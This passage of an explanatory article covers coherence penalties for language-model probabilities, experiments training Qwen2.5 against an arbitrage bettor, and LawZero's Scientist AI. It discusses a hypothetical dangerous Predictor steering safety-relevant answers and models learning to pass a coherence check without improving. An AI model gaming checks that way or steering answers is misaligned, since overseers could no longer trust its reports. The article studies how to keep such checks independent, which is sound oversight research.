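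On new questions, the model's written probabilities for an event and its opposite had totals that differed from 100% by 13.7 points on average, compared with 3.8 points for probabilities recovered from its internal activity. But dividing each written probability by the pair's total reduced the average difference to 0.2 points, and the recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the written ones. The two sets had a correlation of 0.90, so the internal activity held little information that the written answers lacked. Putting the two questions in one prompt and letting the model reason improved both coherence and accuracy.

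The method also can't determine by itself which sign means "likely", because reversing the first number for every question would satisfy the training just as well. For dice questions, anyone can settle this by working out one answer. Hess and Levine suggest searching with larger sets of related claims, several wordings and several layers of the model at once. That would exclude some features that only resemble probability, but a feature that tracked what the builder's lawyers believe could still satisfy every law of probability if their beliefs were coherent.

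### Penalties that need no right answers

Incoherence can supply a training signal without the correct answers that training normally needs. Andrews proposes generating a set of events whose logical relations are known by construction, asking the model for the probability of each, and using the arbitrage profit as a penalty.

The bettor's stakes determine how this penalty changes the model. In the bridge report, the best bettor buys a third of a unit of the material defect and sells a third each of the weld and the steel. Raising a price by one point costs the bettor a third of a point if they bought and gains them a third of a point if they sold. Training therefore pushes the defect's price up and the other two down with equal force. It pushes the weld's 35% down even if that number came from reliable records, because the penalty doesn't depend on where the numbers came from.

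Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each set of questions, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. Each set should include several wordings of the same problem, and a second model could look for problems that expose more violations. Andrews describes similar penalties for inconsistent spending decisions and choices between uncertain payoffs. The proposal has no experiments of its own. Andrews presents the penalties as an addition to other training, because a model could have terrible beliefs and still receive no penalty.

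### Learning from authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training on text causes one kind of incoherence even when it works perfectly. Suppose half the documents about the bridge come from engineers who blame the weld, and half from lawyers who deny that it failed. The engineers use technical language in 80% of their documents and legal language in the rest, and the lawyers do the reverse. A model that predicts this text perfectly will put the probability that the weld failed at 80% after a technical opening and 20% after a legal one, because 80% of the technical documents and 20% of the legal ones blame the weld.

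Each answer is coherent by itself, since the model gives "not the weld" the remaining probability. But a bettor who buys a bet on the weld at the legal answer's price of 0.20 and sells one at the technical answer's price of 0.80 gains 0.60 whatever the cause was, or 0.30 per unit staked. More data or a larger model would only reproduce the 80% and the 20% more exactly.

Dragonevskiy accepts the objection that the model is right to use style as evidence about who wrote a document, but points out that users choose how to phrase their questions, and that a user who writes like a lawyer gives no evidence about the weld. Training to predict text never compares answers to the same question asked in two styles, so it does not train the model to make them match.

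The gap between the two answers depends on how evenly the authors are split. If 95% of the documents came from the engineers, the answers would be about 99% and 83%, a gap of 16 points instead of 60. The argument also holds only if the two questions mean the same thing and carry the same evidence. A user who asks about "the fatigue crack at the weld" has probably read an inspection report, so a higher answer may be correct. Someone has to decide which wordings are equivalent before the bettor can expose an error.

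The theorem applies to models that have only learned to predict text. Commercial assistants receive further training, but that doesn't seem to remove the problem. Dragonevskiy put the same statements to assistant versions of Qwen2.5 as yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. The two answers differed by 30 points on average in the version with 1.5 billion parameters, 4 points with 3 billion and 13 points with 7 billion. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that these gaps fit the theorem but don't confirm it, because other differences between the formats could also have caused them. In one discarded run, a Cyrillic letter that stood for an answer matched the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers.

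### Training against a bettor

In the September 2026 experiments, Dragonevskiy trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to reduce such gaps. Four control runs used only facts with known answers. Four others used the same facts but added a penalty equal to the profit of the best possible bettor, who could bet on a statement and its negation or on one statement in two formats.

The penalty made the confidences more coherent. In the control runs, the confidences in a new statement and its negation typically added up to a total 66 points away from 100%, compared with less than one point in the runs with the bettor. But two of the four runs with the bettor did no better than chance on simple chains of reasoning, such as working out who is tallest from a series of comparisons, while the control runs averaged 95%. The models in those two runs had either moved every confidence to 50%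 or become extremely confident regardless of the truth, and neither pattern leaves the bettor anything to exploit.

Dragonevskiy had predicted this failure and next added a calibration term, a Brier penalty on statements with known answers and on their negations. The table combines the results with those of a later test that used the calibration term without the bettor, with the bettor's profits converted to percentage points.

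| Training | Typical miss for a statement and its negation | Average gap between two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 points | 19 points |
| Facts only | 56 points | 23 points |
| Facts and calibration term | 24 points | 27 points |
| Facts, calibration term and bettor | 0.3 points | 8 points |

With all three parts, eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. Of the other two, one got clearly worse and one narrowly missed the standard. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for the control runs, so training for coherence did not measurably reduce accuracy on those facts. The calibration term alone more than halved the miss on negations, because it taught the model the right answer to both halves of each pair. Only the bettor reduced the gap between formats.

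Training on facts alone made the model less coherent, even though its accuracy rose from 55% to 83%. Developers therefore can't assume that teaching a model correct answers will make its confidences fit together better.

The bettor in these runs knew which statements were related, but the claims in a real report aren't labeled that way. In another experiment, a small network divided its stakes between four genuine opportunities and four false ones, without labels to distinguish them. It learned to put 75% of its money on the genuine ones, and the model that trained against it became about as coherent as in the earlier runs. All of these experiments used short, artificial statements, and Dragonevskiy has not tested the method on ordinary prose.

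The method also needed adjustment for the 7-billion-parameter model. The bettor eliminated the miss on negations, but one of the four runs fell to 51% on new facts. No run collapsed this way in four further runs with a weaker bettor or a stronger calibration term, but four runs are too few to establish that these changes prevent the problem.

That larger model's results also cast doubt on the measure. Before this training, nearly all its confidences were already close to 0% or 100%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model was much less certain. The larger model's apparently better coherence was therefore at least partly overconfidence, and the arbitrage profit can't separate the two. The calibration term can discourage unfounded certainty about facts with known answers, but not about the cause of an unexplained collapse, because there is no known answer to compare with the model's confidence.

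### Scientist AI

LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, wants to base a whole AI system, Scientist AI, on consistent probabilities. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, current assistants learn to please their users, which gives them a stake in the effects of their answers. The central part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, would only estimate how likely statements are to be true.

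Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, plan to label the training data so that claims aren't treated as facts. If the builder's lawyers write that the weld was sound, the data record only that they wrote it. "The weld was sound" becomes a separate statement, which may help explain what the lawyers, engineers and inspectors each wrote, and the Predictor must estimate whether it is true. If this worked, it would remove the cause of the incoherence in Dragonevskiy's example, because the answer about the weld would no longer imitate any author.

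The training objective is lowest when the Predictor gives the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and the data. It also penalizes inconsistent probabilities among the statements in an explanation. If the Predictor explains the collapse by a cold winter that made the steel brittle, it must give a probability for a cold winter and probabilities for brittle steel with and without one. Together, these must agree with its overall probability for brittle steel. If they don't, they violate the law of total probability and raise the penalty, even if the explanation sounds plausible.

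Bengio and colleagues recognize that a dangerous Predictor might still give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. In addition to the consistency penalty, they rely on an argument that such a Predictor would need many coordinated errors. They argue that few possible Predictors make these errors, and that training would not favor them because it never rewards an answer for its effects. They bound the probability of a dangerous Predictor by multiplying two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and the second is the factor by which training can increase that share. If the first were one in a million and the second 100, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. They give reasons to expect both to be small but do not measure either.

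Scientist AI is still mainly a design. The 2026 paper lists what the data labelling must achieve but gives no finished method. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described it as a system researchers were still building.

### What training does to the check

An incoherent answer is useful evidence because the model was not trained to pass the check. Once training rewards passing, a pass may mean less. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a coherence check flags 100 of the 200 bad ones. Training might teach the model to judge the evidence better, so that the 100 flagged answers become good. Or it might teach the model to make those answers coherent without improving them. Every remaining bad answer passes in both cases, but 100 answers are bad in the first case and 200 in the second. The overseer can't tell from the check which case occurred.

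In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, some models became coherent but lost accuracy, while in the second, most became coherent and stayed accurate. Dragonevskiy could distinguish these outcomes only by testing the models on questions with known answers. *Latent Coherence* found that large gaps went with large errors, but in models that had not been trained for this kind of consistency. That link might be weaker in a system like Scientist AI, whose training would penalize the same gaps.

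This is a reason to keep some checks out of training. In Dragonevskiy's design, a fixed, separate program audits the model, rather than the bettor that trained it. Testing with new wordings can also reveal errors that don't show up with the trained ones. After Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, had trained on "it is not the case that", its confidences in a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 100%. With the unfamiliar phrase "it is false that", the typical error rose to about one point. That was still far below a control model's 25 points, so most of the improvement carried over to the new phrase.

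A check can lose its independence even if it is left out of the training penalty. Training on negations and formats also made Qwen2.5 more coherent about chains of comparisons, which the bettor never used. This is good if the model has learned something general, but a check on such chains is then no longer fully independent. A check also loses independence when developers use it to choose between versions of a model. Every 200 steps, Dragonevskiy scored the model on a separate set of facts and bets and kept the version with the best combined score, so that set could no longer serve as an independent test. An overseer would do better to reserve whole kinds of relation, such as conjunctions or conditional claims, and look at the results only after the developers have chosen their final model.

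The opposing view is that coherence is worth having even if the check becomes less useful. A council that divides its budget by incoherent probabilities will waste money whatever people can learn about the model from them, and it would be odd to leave a known fault in place as a warning. This is a strong argument for training with a calibration term, but it doesn't require developers to train on every check. Where outcomes are available, they can also train on accuracy alone, which reduced violations in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* even though coherence was not a target.

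Repairing the answers afterwards avoids much of the conflict because it leaves the model unchanged. The council can use the repaired 55%, 30%, 25% and 45% for its budget, while the engineer investigates why the model first gave 50%, 35%, 30% and 45%. The report has to include both sets of numbers, because the engineer couldn't see the disagreement that prompted the investigation from the repaired set alone.
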